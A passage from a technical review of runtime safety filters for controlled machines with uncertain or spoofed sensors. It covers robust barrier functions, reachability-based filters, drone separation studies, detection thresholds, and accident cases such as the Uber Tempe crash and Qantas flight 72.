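The robust filter does better with the 2-metre error only because these settings give it a larger margin. A measurement-robust filter with a bound of 1.5 metres would move the cart identically. The two methods differ on machines where the effect of an action depends on the state. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that if the actuators have no limits, their robust condition can be met whenever the ordinary one can, which is not true of the measurement-robust condition. Real actuators have limits, so the robust condition may also have no solution in practice.

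Choosing γ₁ and γ₂ still requires some idea of the error. In one simulation, a vehicle had to stay in a corridor while following a path that partly lay outside it. The sensor error always made the vehicle appear further from the edge than it was. With an ordinary filter, the vehicle left the safe set at an error of 0.1. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, it stayed so close to the middle of the corridor that it hardly followed the path. Very large values can even reduce the tolerable error, because they make the commands change sharply with small changes in the estimate, which raises L_k.

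In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the machine runs. Their filter samples possible true states around the current estimate, calculates how much the command would vary among them, and picks the values that enlarge the safe set least. They tested it on a tracked robot that had to avoid two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. A camera and inertial sensors provided the position estimate and a 95 per cent confidence interval, which served as the error bound.

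With γ₁ and γ₂ at zero, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed positive values, it stayed safe but deviated from its intended path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive version. Another version, which set its margins by the estimated distance from danger and ignored changes in the size of the error, was safe in simulation but violated the safety limits on the real robot.

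The adaptive filter's success is encouraging, but its guarantee is weaker in practice than in the theorem, because a 95 per cent interval excludes some errors by design. The largest change in command across the sampled states may also be smaller than the true maximum.

| Filter | Keeps the machine in the original safe set if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | The state estimate is exact | No general guarantee |
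| Measurement-robust | The error is within the assumed bound and some action meets the condition | No guarantee |
| Robust | The error is at most γ₁/L_k | Guarantees a larger set, up to a limit |
| Adaptive robust | The error is at most γ₁/L_k throughout the safe set, where γ₁ varies with the state | Guarantees a larger set, up to a limit |

A guarantee for a larger set is useful only if the designer has left enough margin for that whole set to be safe. On the raised platform, for instance, a set that extends half a metre past the edge includes states in which the robot has already fallen.

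### Safety as a game

A designer has to find a barrier function before using it, and the safe set it defines may be smaller than necessary. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead calculates the largest possible safe set. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the machine safe and an opponent chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to make it fail.

Let c(x) be a safety margin that is negative when the machine breaks a rule, and let f(x, u, d) be the next state after action u and disturbance d. The calculation starts at the end of the game, where V_T(x) = c(x), and works backwards:

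$$V_k(x) = \min\Big( c(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big).$$

As the game gets longer, V_k approaches the value function V, which is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if both sides play optimally. For the car 30 metres from the wall, V is 5 metres, because full braking takes 25. If the opponent can make the road slippery enough to reduce braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared, V falls to 1.4 metres. The safe set is all states where V is at least zero.

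The standard filter passes an action if V will still be at least zero at the next state under the worst disturbance, which means the machine will stay in the safe set. Otherwise it substitutes the action that maximizes this worst-case value. The calculation uses the measured state, so a sensor error can make the filter intervene too late.

### GUARDIAN

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, extend this filter to machines that estimate their state with a neural network. Small changes to a network's input can greatly change its output, so the size of a disturbance in a camera image says little about the error it will cause in the position estimate. GUARDIAN calculates a bound on that error in every cycle:

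1. It receives an observation, such as an image, in which each value may be wrong by up to ε.
2. A verification program calculates the lowest and highest estimates the network could produce for any observation within ε of the one received. One of these is the estimate the network would have made without the disturbance.
3. GUARDIAN widens this range by the largest error the network makes on undisturbed observations, which engineers measure after training. The result is the uncertainty set X.
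4. For the proposed action u, it finds the lowest value of V that could follow from any state in the set and any disturbance:

$$\Phi(X, u) = \min_{s \in X,\; d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big).$$

5. If Φ is at least zero, the action passes. Otherwise GUARDIAN replaces it with the action that has the highest Φ.

Even the best action may have a negative Φ, which means it would be unsafe for some state in the uncertainty set. The theorem shows that the real machine still stays in the safe set if it starts there and two assumptions hold. The first, which engineers can check in advance, is that near the edge of the safe set, V is smooth and changing the control in one direction helps in every state of a given region. The second is that the uncertainty set is small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, all the states in it that could become unsafe within one step lie in a single such region. GUARDIAN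 has to check this while the machine is running, because the size of the uncertainty set depends on the observation.

The proof is easiest to follow for an aircraft near the left edge of a runway. Turning right helps in every state the sensors allow, so the action with the highest Φ is a full right turn. Because the aircraft is in the safe set, some unknown rudder angle would keep it there. A full right turn is at least as far to the right as that angle, so it is at least as safe.

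### Tests of GUARDIAN

Rober and colleagues tested this case in a flight simulator, on a camera-guided taxiing task like the one Lin and colleagues analysed. The aircraft moved at 5 metres per second and again had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Its camera images had 8 by 16 pixels, and an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021, about 2 per cent of the range if values run from 0 to 1. The aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Computing each step took about 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1-second control cycle.

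For about 3 metres of the journey, the uncertainty set extended beyond the safe set. GUARDIAN commanded a full right turn, as in the proof. To check that this was safe for every state the aircraft might have been in, the researchers simulated 100,000 trajectories from different starting points in the set. All stayed on the runway.

These simulations provide less evidence than 100,000 independent tests would, because all the trajectories used the commands from a single run and the researchers moved states back into the uncertainty set whenever they left it. The disturbances were also random, and random sampling can miss the worst sequence, as Lin and colleagues found with their rover. The simulations support the theorem for this run, but they do not show how often the filter would work against other attacks or from other starting points.

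In another test, a vehicle estimated its position by measuring its distances to four landmarks, and each measurement could be wrong by 0.05. With the landmarks in a triangular layout, the same measurement error caused larger position errors in some places than in others. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the boundary where position errors were larger, and all 20 simulated trajectories were safe. The standard Hamilton–Jacobi filter did not keep the vehicle safe.

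The researchers also compared GUARDIAN with the three robust barrier-function filters on a machine that moves along a line and has to stay between two limits. They made its sensor much less reliable near the lower limit. At positions 5 per cent inside each limit, a given sensor error shifts the estimate about 20 times as far near the lower limit as near the upper one.

With sensor errors of 0.1, GUARDIAN let the machine get close to the upper limit but kept it farther from the lower one. The robust filter was equally conservative at both, because it assumed the same maximum error everywhere. The measurement-robust filter used the same uncertainty sets as GUARDIAN but was more conservative. The adaptive filter let the machine cross the lower limit. With the error doubled, the measurement-robust filter could no longer find a permitted action, and the other two barrier-function filters no longer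 guaranteed the original safe set. GUARDIAN still kept the machine safe.

This comparison favours GUARDIAN because its developers chose the task and, as they acknowledge, the other filters were not designed for attacks. On a line, the direction away from a limit is also always clear. The test does show the benefit of calculating a separate error bound for each observation, but a designer could do the same for a measurement-robust filter.

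### What the guarantee requires

GUARDIAN's theorem applies only when its two error bounds hold. The first, a limit of 0.021 on the change to each pixel, does not cover dirt on the lens, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The second, a bound on the network's error on undisturbed images, comes from a calibration that may not have included snow or low sun. Either bound may also become wrong during operation, so the layer needs a way to detect that a sensor has degraded.

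The theorem also covers only machines with a single control input, such as a rudder angle. With one input, "further right" has a clear meaning, and the best action is at one end of the range. When there are two inputs, the action with the best worst case might not suit the true state. The landmark vehicle had two inputs, but its sideways and forward motion were independent, so the researchers could build a separate filter for each. This would not work for a car's steering and braking, because the effect of steering depends on speed.

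Computing V usually requires a grid of states like the one Lin and colleagues used, and the number of grid points rises steeply with the number of state variables. At the density of their grid, a drone with twelve variables would need 10²⁴ points. Even if the designer computes V before deployment, no computer could store a table that large. Rober and colleagues suggest learning an approximation of V instead, but the designer would then also have to bound the approximation error.

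The verification program must run every cycle. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but a one-megapixel camera image has about 8,000 times as many pixels as the images in the taxiing test. Such programs also tend to produce looser bounds for larger networks, which enlarges the uncertainty set and makes the filter more conservative.

### Tolerating a few corrupted sensors

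Assuming a limit on the size of the error is wrong for some faults, such as false satellite-navigation signals, which can shift a position reading by kilometres. Filters for these faults instead assume that at most a certain number of sensors are corrupted and that those sensors' readings could have any value.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers a machine with p sensors, where an unknown set of up to s sensors is corrupted. The method checks whether the recent readings from each group of p − s sensors are consistent with each other and with the physics of the machine. If they are, the state they imply is plausible. At least one group contains only working sensors and always passes this test, so the true state is always among the plausible ones. The filter then looks for an action that meets the barrier condition for every plausible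 state.

The number of plausible states depends on how much redundancy the sensors provide. If two speedometers read 10 and 20 metres per second and at most one may be corrupted, both speeds are plausible. If a third also reads 10, only 10 is plausible. When up to s sensors may be corrupted, the true state is the only plausible one if engineers could remove any 2s sensors and still determine the state from the rest. If they could remove only s, there may be several plausible states, but only finitely many. With even less redundancy, there can be infinitely many.

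In a simulation, a vehicle had two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and each of its two velocities. Three of the eight sensors were corrupted. The method found four plausible states and kept the vehicle within its limits. But engineers can guarantee much less before seeing any readings. With even one sensor corrupted, the paper's theorem covers limits on this vehicle's velocity but not on its position, because two position sensors can disagree by any amount.

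*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) added bounded noise on the working sensors, which turns each plausible state into a small region. The researchers tested the filter on a drone that had to stay inside a square 6 metres wide while one position reading was corrupted in four different ways. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in three of the four cases. After the secure filter took over, it stayed inside in all four. But the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first until the researchers corrupted it. Two real sensors always disagree slightly, so telling a fault from noise would be harder.

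*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to nonlinear systems, with similar redundancy requirements.

The number of possible sensor groups grows quickly with the number of sensors. There are 56 ways to choose which three of eight sensors to ignore and 38,760 ways to choose six of twenty. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) aims to reduce the computation this requires. A limit on the number of corrupted sensors can also be misleading, because the same false signal can corrupt two satellite receivers at once. Fog that slightly degrades every camera exceeds such a limit, though a limit on the size of the error might cover it.

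### When no action is safe for every state

All these filters can reach a point where no action is safe for every state in the uncertainty set. Suppose the cart has to stay between two lines 4 metres apart and its position error is up to 3 metres. When the sensor places it in the middle, it may already be past either line, and moving in either direction could take it further out. Similarly, GUARDIAN's guarantee for its one-dimensional machine holds as long as the uncertainty set does not extend past both ends of the safe range at once.

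The filters differ in what they do when no action passes the check. Dean and colleagues let the filter break the barrier condition at a high penalty, so that it always returns an action. They say this action may not keep the machine safe, although a small violation has a limited effect. GUARDIAN applies the action whose worst case is least bad, but there is no guarantee if the set is too large for the theorem. The secure drone filter commands zero velocity. Tan and colleagues prove that their filter is safe if it can always find a permitted action, but they say this is hard to verify in general and that under some attacks every action carries a risk.

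A designer can make this situation less likely by having the system act before the set grows too large. GUARDIAN and the barrier-function filters check the current set and do not plan for a larger one in the next cycle. A car approaching a foggy stretch at full speed may therefore pass every check until its camera loses the road, and by then neither braking nor steering may be safe for all the positions it could be in. If the car slows down while it can still see, it has more options when it reaches the fog.

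## Correcting the observation instead of overriding the action

The filters in the previous section all act on the primary controller's output. A safety layer can also act on the controller's input, by changing the observation before the controller chooses an action. If a car's radar measures a wall at 30 metres and may be wrong by up to 3 metres, the layer could pass 27 metres to the driving network and then carry out whatever action the network proposes. This helps only if the network brakes for a wall 27 metres away.

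Roboticists already edit observations for other reasons. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) describes a method that alters parts of a robot's camera images that are irrelevant to its task but influence its network. With these edits, robots performed almost normally among distracting objects and backgrounds that otherwise cut success rates by up to 40 per cent.

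*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated drones whose satellite-based position readings were wrong. The observation filter prevented most conflicts, while the action filter made no measurable difference.

### Two filters with the same worst case

In each episode, about 65 delivery drones fly along crossing and merging routes at a cruising speed of 20 metres per second. Once a second, a neural network (the policy) on each drone chooses whether to slow down or speed up by 2.57 metres per second, or hold its speed. The network receives the drone's own state and the positions, headings and speeds that nearby drones broadcast. The critical failure is a conflict, in which two drones come within 100 metres of each other. The policy was trained only with accurate positions and without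 a filter.

The observation o that a drone receives is a mixture of the true state s and a false state ξ:

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi.$$

An attacker chooses ξ to hide danger, making drones look further apart and slower to converge than they are. The false state can differ from the truth by at most 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. The position limit scales with the degree of degradation, R, so the error is at most 60R metres per coordinate. Headings come from other sensors, and the study assumes they are correct.

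Neither filter receives R as an input, so the designer sets an assumed level, R_max, from which both filters calculate the same worst-case state. For each pair of drones, the filters shift each drone's position towards the other's by 60R_max metres along each axis, which is 42 metres at R_max = 0.7. They also adjust the speeds so that the drones converge as fast as the assumed error allows.

The observation filter gives this worst-case state to the network and accepts the network's choice. The action filter leaves the network's input alone and checks its choice with a barrier function,

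$$h = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\, r \cdot v,$$

where r is the relative position and v the relative velocity. The last term is negative when the drones are converging, and α, measured in seconds, sets its weight. A choice passes if h one second later is at least 80 per cent of its present value. If it fails, the filter takes the nearest choice that passes, or the least bad one if none does.

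Suppose α is 5 seconds and the worst-case state has two drones 250 metres apart, closing at 20 metres per second. Then h is 27,500, and it must be at least 22,000 a second later. Holding speed would lower h to 19,900, but slowing down would leave it at about 23,800. If the network outputs "hold speed", the filter makes the drone slow down.

### Results

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting. With the action filter, conflict rates and separation distances were statistically indistinguishable from those of the network alone at every R_max they tried. The observation filter gave these results at R_max = 0.7:

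| Degradation R | Conflicts per episode, no filter | Conflicts per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Reported average | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The six rows average 0.27 and 0.035, so the reported averages probably cover all 21 levels in the experiment. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres.

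The filter's benefit under degradation is far too large to be chance, with 31 conflicts against 1 in 100 episodes at R = 0.5. But a single conflict in 100 episodes, a rate of 0.01, is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.06, so the differences between 0.01 and 0.02 could easily be chance. The increase from 2 conflicts to 8 with accurate positions is also uncertain. If the filter had no effect there and conflicts occurred independently, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine.

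If that increase is real, it matters a lot, because most drones probably have good positions most of the time. The filter adds 0.06 conflicts per episode at R = 0 and removes 0.30 at R = 0.5, so in a fleet that alternates between these two conditions, it reduces total conflicts only if positions are degraded in more than a sixth of episodes. An operator who could tell when positions were degraded could switch the filter on only then.

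### Too trusting and too cautious

Varying R and R_max together traces out a failure surface, with one axis for the actual conditions and one for the designer's assumption.

| Assumed level R_max | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Too trusting | From R = 0.25 upwards, conflict rates approach those without a filter |
| 0.7 | Balanced | Few conflicts at any level of degradation |
| 1.0 | Too cautious | With accurate positions, more conflicts than without a filter |

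The filter at R_max = 0.7 meets a limit of 0.05 conflicts per episode at the four middle levels of R in the results, but not at R = 0 or R = 1. The results include only 8 conflicts at each of those two levels, so the true rates there could be above or below the limit.

The results probably have this shape because the attack and the correction shift the drones' observed positions in opposite directions. The attacker moves them apart by up to 60R metres each along each axis, and the filter moves them back by 60R_max. If the attacker uses the full allowance, the two shifts cancel when R equals R_max, and the network receives roughly the true positions. At R_max = 0.7, the drones appear 84 metres too close along each axis when R is 0, and 36 metres too far apart when R is 1.

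If this explanation is right, the benefit may be smaller for ordinary errors. Satellite signals that reflect off buildings shift the measured position in a direction unrelated to the traffic, so the filter's 42-metre correction would sometimes add to the error. Zongo and Wei argue that their worst-case attack covers milder errors, but drones using their filter had more conflicts with no error than at R = 0.5. There could therefore be more conflicts if an attacker able to reach R = 0.5 left the signal alone, and perhaps more still if the attacker made drones look too close.

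*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) treats this problem more strictly, by finding the largest deviation in observations at which a fixed policy's value is guaranteed to stay above a threshold. The worst-case value cannot rise as the permitted deviation grows, so bisection can find this limit. By this worst-case standard, the drone filter's conflict rate at every R would be at least its rate at R = 0, about 0.08.

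### Why the action filter made no difference

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to the components' different time horizons. The barrier check covers only the next second, but the network has learned to resolve encounters through a series of speed changes, and overriding one change can spoil the series. Correcting the observation lets the network plan its own response.

One-step filters don't consider how much they will have to intervene later. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, gave a barrier filter a learned estimate of this future intervention. In a simulated flight past two obstacles, the filter made a small correction at the start, when the proposed command was still permitted, and avoided larger ones near the obstacles. Over 100 test flights, total intervention fell by about half. The ordinary filter also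 completed all 100 flights safely, so ignoring future intervention made its corrections larger but didn't cause collisions.

The override rates are a bigger problem for Zongo and Wei's explanation. With R_max at 0.7 or below, the action filter changed relatively few of the network's choices, so it can't have disrupted many manoeuvres. It mostly let through the choices that led to conflicts. It overrode almost everything only when R_max was 1 and degradation was low.

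The filter also nearly always had a choice that passed its check. Two converging drones cannot come within 100 metres of each other unless h first becomes negative, so if the barrier filter's assumptions had held, it should have prevented almost all conflicts at R_max = 1, where the assumed error covers every attack in the test. At least one assumption must have failed. One possibility is the assumption that the other drone holds its speed and neither drone turns, because every drone adjusts its speed and the routes bend.

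The worst-case formulas, as printed, can produce a less dangerous reading than the original. If two drones are only 10 metres apart along one axis, moving each 42 metres toward the other makes them swap places and puts them 74 metres apart. Both filters share this flaw, so it can't explain why one worked and the other didn't.

The barrier function is designed by hand, and its results depend on α. For drones closing at 20 metres per second, h becomes negative at 110 metres if α is 1 second, at 162 metres if it is 5, and at 424 metres if it is 20. Zongo and Wei describe the action filter's conflict rate as moderate when α is 1 second and close to that of the network alone when α is 10 seconds, which suggests that a better barrier would have helped somewhat. For 20 seconds, they report worse results than with no filter in the text, but similar results in a figure caption.

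α had almost no effect on the observation filter, which they also count in the filter's favour. It could hardly have had more, because α does not appear in their formulas for the worst-case positions and speeds.

They also suggest that having only three possible actions limits the action filter to coarse corrections, but the observation filter worked with the same three. Small steps do favour a controller that starts early, because a drone needs eight of them to remove a closing speed of 20 metres per second. In this respect, the results fit the idea of planning ahead. The experiment is good evidence against this barrier function on this network, but much weaker evidence against action filters in general.

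### The case for action filters

As Zongo and Wei acknowledge, an action filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy. An observation filter, however, is only as safe as the policy's response to the corrected observation. If the policy does not respond to danger, or the worst-case state is unlike anything in its training, the correction does not help.

The difference between correcting observations and overriding actions is clearest when the primary controller is trying to cross a safety limit. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested an action filter on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The filter gradually blended the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the jet approached a limit. Pilots deliberately tried to fly through an altitude floor, a ceiling and the edge of a permitted area, and the filter stopped them each time.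 Correcting the instruments would not have stopped them, because they already knew where the limits were.

The guarantee depends on the filter's model of the aircraft. The load on the pilot exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the modeled ones. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. These flights tested how the filter handled unsafe commands and did not test degraded sensors.

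Many problems between filters and learned policies arise because the policy never trained with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce long-run performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes only unsafe actions, so a policy trained with it can still learn any safe behaviour, including the best one. A filter that relies on poor sensors generally can't meet that assumption.

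Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, trained a policy for aircraft by switching on an action filter halfway through training and penalising crowded encounters. In a test with three real drones, the flight took 12.95 seconds. It took 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, because the filter forced one drone to miss a waypoint and go round again. In simulations of eight air taxis merging into one corridor, the policy trained with the filter cut the share of time in near-collisions from 0.055 to 0.021 per cent. Where two corridors crossed, the shares were practically equal. The filter's guarantee covers only two aircraft at a time. The flights also did not test poor sensing, because a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions.

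Two other studies support training with the filter but show that a policy can come to depend on it. In *FAITH* (2026), leaving out this training lowered task performance and slightly reduced safety. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with a filter did much worse without it.

Retraining a policy isn't always practical, but a policy that hasn't been retrained can get stuck. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched between the policy and a safe controller kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also prevented it from lifting the bag. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) offers a compromise for policies that can propose several actions for the same observation. The method draws eight proposals, discards those that fail a safety check, and carries out the remaining one that a second network rates most likely to complete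 the task. It edits an action only if all eight fail.

In a simulation with a moving obstacle, a robot arm completed its task without breaking the safety rule in 34 per cent of episodes with no filter, 61 per cent with an ordinary action filter and 89 per cent with the new method. Without the second network's ratings, the new method succeeded in only 60 per cent. Keeping to the policy's own proposals was therefore, by itself, no better than the ordinary filter in this test. This is evidence against a general rule that filters should preserve the policy's authority. The ordinary filter also clearly helped, even though the policy had never trained with it.

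### Training on corrupted observations

A designer can also train the policy to handle bad sensors. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) has the policy track which true states are possible and learn to act for the worst of them. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) used false observations to train drones for the same kind of traffic.

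In their model, R is a probability. At each step, the drone receives the true state with probability 1 − R and a false one with probability R, so the values of R are not comparable with those in the filter study. The false state is

$$\Xi = S - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big),$$

where V is a network's estimate of future reward and κ lists the largest permitted errors, including 60 metres, 2 metres per second and 5 degrees of heading. The formula shifts every number in the observation by its full allowance in the direction that lowers V. This takes one calculation instead of a search, and it is close to the true worst case if the errors are small and V is smooth.

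Training began with accurate observations and continued with values of R up to 0.5. The training objective had two extra terms. The first rewarded the policy for choosing similar actions under true and false observations, and the second for staying close to its original behaviour when observations were true. Both were necessary. With only the first term, the policy had many conflicts even with perfect sensors.

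| Policy | Conflicts near zero up to | Conflicts per episode at R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true observations | R ≈ 0.25 | About 18 |
| Trained on false observations too | R ≈ 0.35 | About 5 |

With accurate observations, the policy with the extra training was about as safe as the one without it. Beyond R = 0.35, the extra training reduced conflicts but did not eliminate them. The paper also proves that the expected loss of reward grows at most in proportion to R, but this bound does not apply to conflicts.

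This attack tends to make the drone's surroundings look more dangerous than they are, because it lowers the estimated reward, whereas the attack in the filter study hides danger. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy received these pessimistic observations almost all the time and still had about 18 conflicts per episode. Pessimistic input alone evidently does not make this kind of policy safe, which fits the suggestion that the observation filter worked largely by cancelling the attack. The comparison is loose because the training attack also altered headings and started and stopped at random.

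Zongo and Wei expect the two methods to work well together, but they tested their filter only on a policy without the extra training. That training also doesn't cover gradual attacks. Zongo and colleagues drew each step's corruption independently, but a real spoofer may first match the genuine satellite signal and then pull the reported position away slowly enough that the motion looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

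## Detecting degraded sensing in time

A drone needs a degradation detector to switch on a filter like Zongo and Wei's only when its position data is degraded. The detector checks whether sensor data is still good enough to act on. Depending on the result, a gate passes commands, slows the machine, warns a driver or brings in a backup controller.

The detector can make three errors. In a missed detection, sensing is degraded and the detector never reports it. In a late detection, the report comes when the machine or its driver no longer has time to respond safely. In a false alarm, the detector reports degradation although the sensors are working well enough. A benchmark that scores images one at a time measures missed detections and false alarms, but it can't identify late detections, because whether a report is late depends on the machine's speed, its brakes and how far it can see.

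### The time budget in fog

A car drives at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) through fog in which its camera can make out an obstacle 60 metres away. With brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared, it needs 25²/(2 × 6) = 52 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry appears at the limit of visibility, the car has 8 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.3 seconds. For a speed v, a visible distance D and a deceleration a, the time available for detection and response is

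$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

| Time until the brakes act | Distance left for braking | Result at 25 m/s | Highest speed at which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 52.5 m | Stops just in time | 25.1 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 47.5 m | Hits the lorry at 7 m/s | 24.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 35 m | Hits it at 14 m/s | 21.5 m/s |
| 2.5 s | None | Hits it at 25 m/s | 15.7 m/s |

In the earlier example of data age, the steps from exposing an image to building up brake pressure took 0.2 seconds. That leaves 0.1 seconds, enough for one more image from a camera that takes ten a second. Above 26.8 metres per second, even an instant response would be too late.

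The last row of the table matters for cars that rely on a human to take over, because American road designers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to react and brake. At this speed, a warning that comes when the lorry appears is too late for such a driver, who needs an early warning about the fog. Slowing gently from 25 to 15.7 metres per second, at 2 metres per second squared, takes almost five seconds and 95 metres, so the detector has to react while visibility is still falling.

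### Thresholds and persistence

Most detectors calculate a score for each image or reading and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more degradation but also causes more false alarms. Designers often require the score to stay above the threshold for several readings in a row.

Suppose a camera takes ten images a second. In clear conditions the detector's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and in fog the mean rises to 3. If each image exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of images until m in a row exceed it is

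$$\frac{1 - p^m}{(1-p)\,p^m}.$$

The same formula gives the time to detect fog and the time between false alarms, with a different p for each.

| Threshold | Images in a row | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect fog | Fog detected within three images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.1 s | 99.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 hours | 0.4 s | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 4,700 hours | 0.9 s | 0% |
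| 3 | 1 | 74 seconds | 0.2 s | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 15 hours | 0.6 s | 38% |

At the lower threshold, using three images instead of one makes an unusable detector tolerable, but it takes 0.3 seconds, which is all the time the car in the fog has.

In real driving, neighbouring images resemble each other, so their scores tend to be similar. Low sun can keep the score high for a minute while the road is still visible enough in the images, and thin dust can keep it just under the threshold until the vehicle crashes. Persistence therefore helps less than the table suggests, and a better score would help more than persistence does. If fog raised the mean to 5 instead of 3, a threshold of 4 on single images would give one false alarm in about 53 minutes of driving and still detect the fog within three images 99.6 per cent of the time.

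An automated Uber test car with a persistence requirement on its braking killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Its sensors were working. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed, the system stopped using her earlier track, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

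The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing needless emergency manoeuvres. During that second, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

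The hold probably wasted less time than the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising the emergency, which would have been ample time for a full stop. When the hold began, the car was about 22 metres from her and moving at roughly 19 metres per second. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 7 metres per second. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 15 metres per second. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber removed the hold afterwards.

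### Limits, cross-checks and voting

A detector can check that a reading is in a plausible range and that it isn't changing faster than a set limit. A car's speed cannot change by 5 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so a speed reading that jumps by that much is wrong. The limits have to be wide enough to allow every legitimate manoeuvre.

A second sensor allows a cross-check, and a third allows a vote. Rushby's *HACMS kickoff meeting*, a set of slides for a US military research programme on secure vehicles, describes the traditional rule. The system uses the middle of three readings, or the average if only two sensors are left, and rejects any sensor that is not within 15 per cent of the others. One drawback is that the output can jump when a sensor drops out of the vote.

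A large tolerance for disagreement between sensors can hide a failure. The X-29, an experimental American jet, measured airspeed with one probe on its nose and two on its sides. Its computer used the nose probe's reading as long as it was within a set tolerance of both side readings. Engineers had made the tolerance large because the side probes were inaccurate in some kinds of flight. They discovered late that if the nose probe failed and read zero at low speed, the reading would still be within tolerance. The computer would have accepted it, and the aircraft would have become unstable and gone out of control. Rushby counts 162 flights that had been at risk.

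Alternatively, each sensor can report an interval that contains the true value as long as the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals, so the computer can take the range from the smallest to the largest value that this many intervals contain. If three range sensors report 27–33, 28–31 and 36–40 metres and at most one is faulty, the result is 28–31 metres. The third sensor must be faulty because its interval lies entirely outside this range. A faulty sensor whose interval overlaps the range goes unnoticed, but the range still contains the true value.

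This rule, due to Marzullo, can react sharply to small changes. With intervals of 20–24, 24–28 and 26–30 metres, it gives 24–28. If the first sensor's interval shrinks to 20–23.9, the result becomes 26–28, which adds two metres to the distance used by a safety layer that plans for the shortest distance. Schmid's rule avoids this jump by taking the interval from the (f+1)th largest lower bound to the (f+1)th smallest upper bound, which is 24–28 metres in both cases.

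Voting over time can also fail. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false values. The aircraft's flight computers include a safety layer that pushes the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets high enough to risk a stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident (2011) explains how false data reached this safety layer.

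The flight computers compared the three units' angles of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They permanently rejected a unit only if the difference lasted more than a second. The faulty unit's spikes were shorter than that, so the computers never rejected it. Each spike triggered the 1.2-second hold, which normally outlasted it. But the computers accepted whatever reading they received when the hold ended, and twice another spike arrived at that moment.

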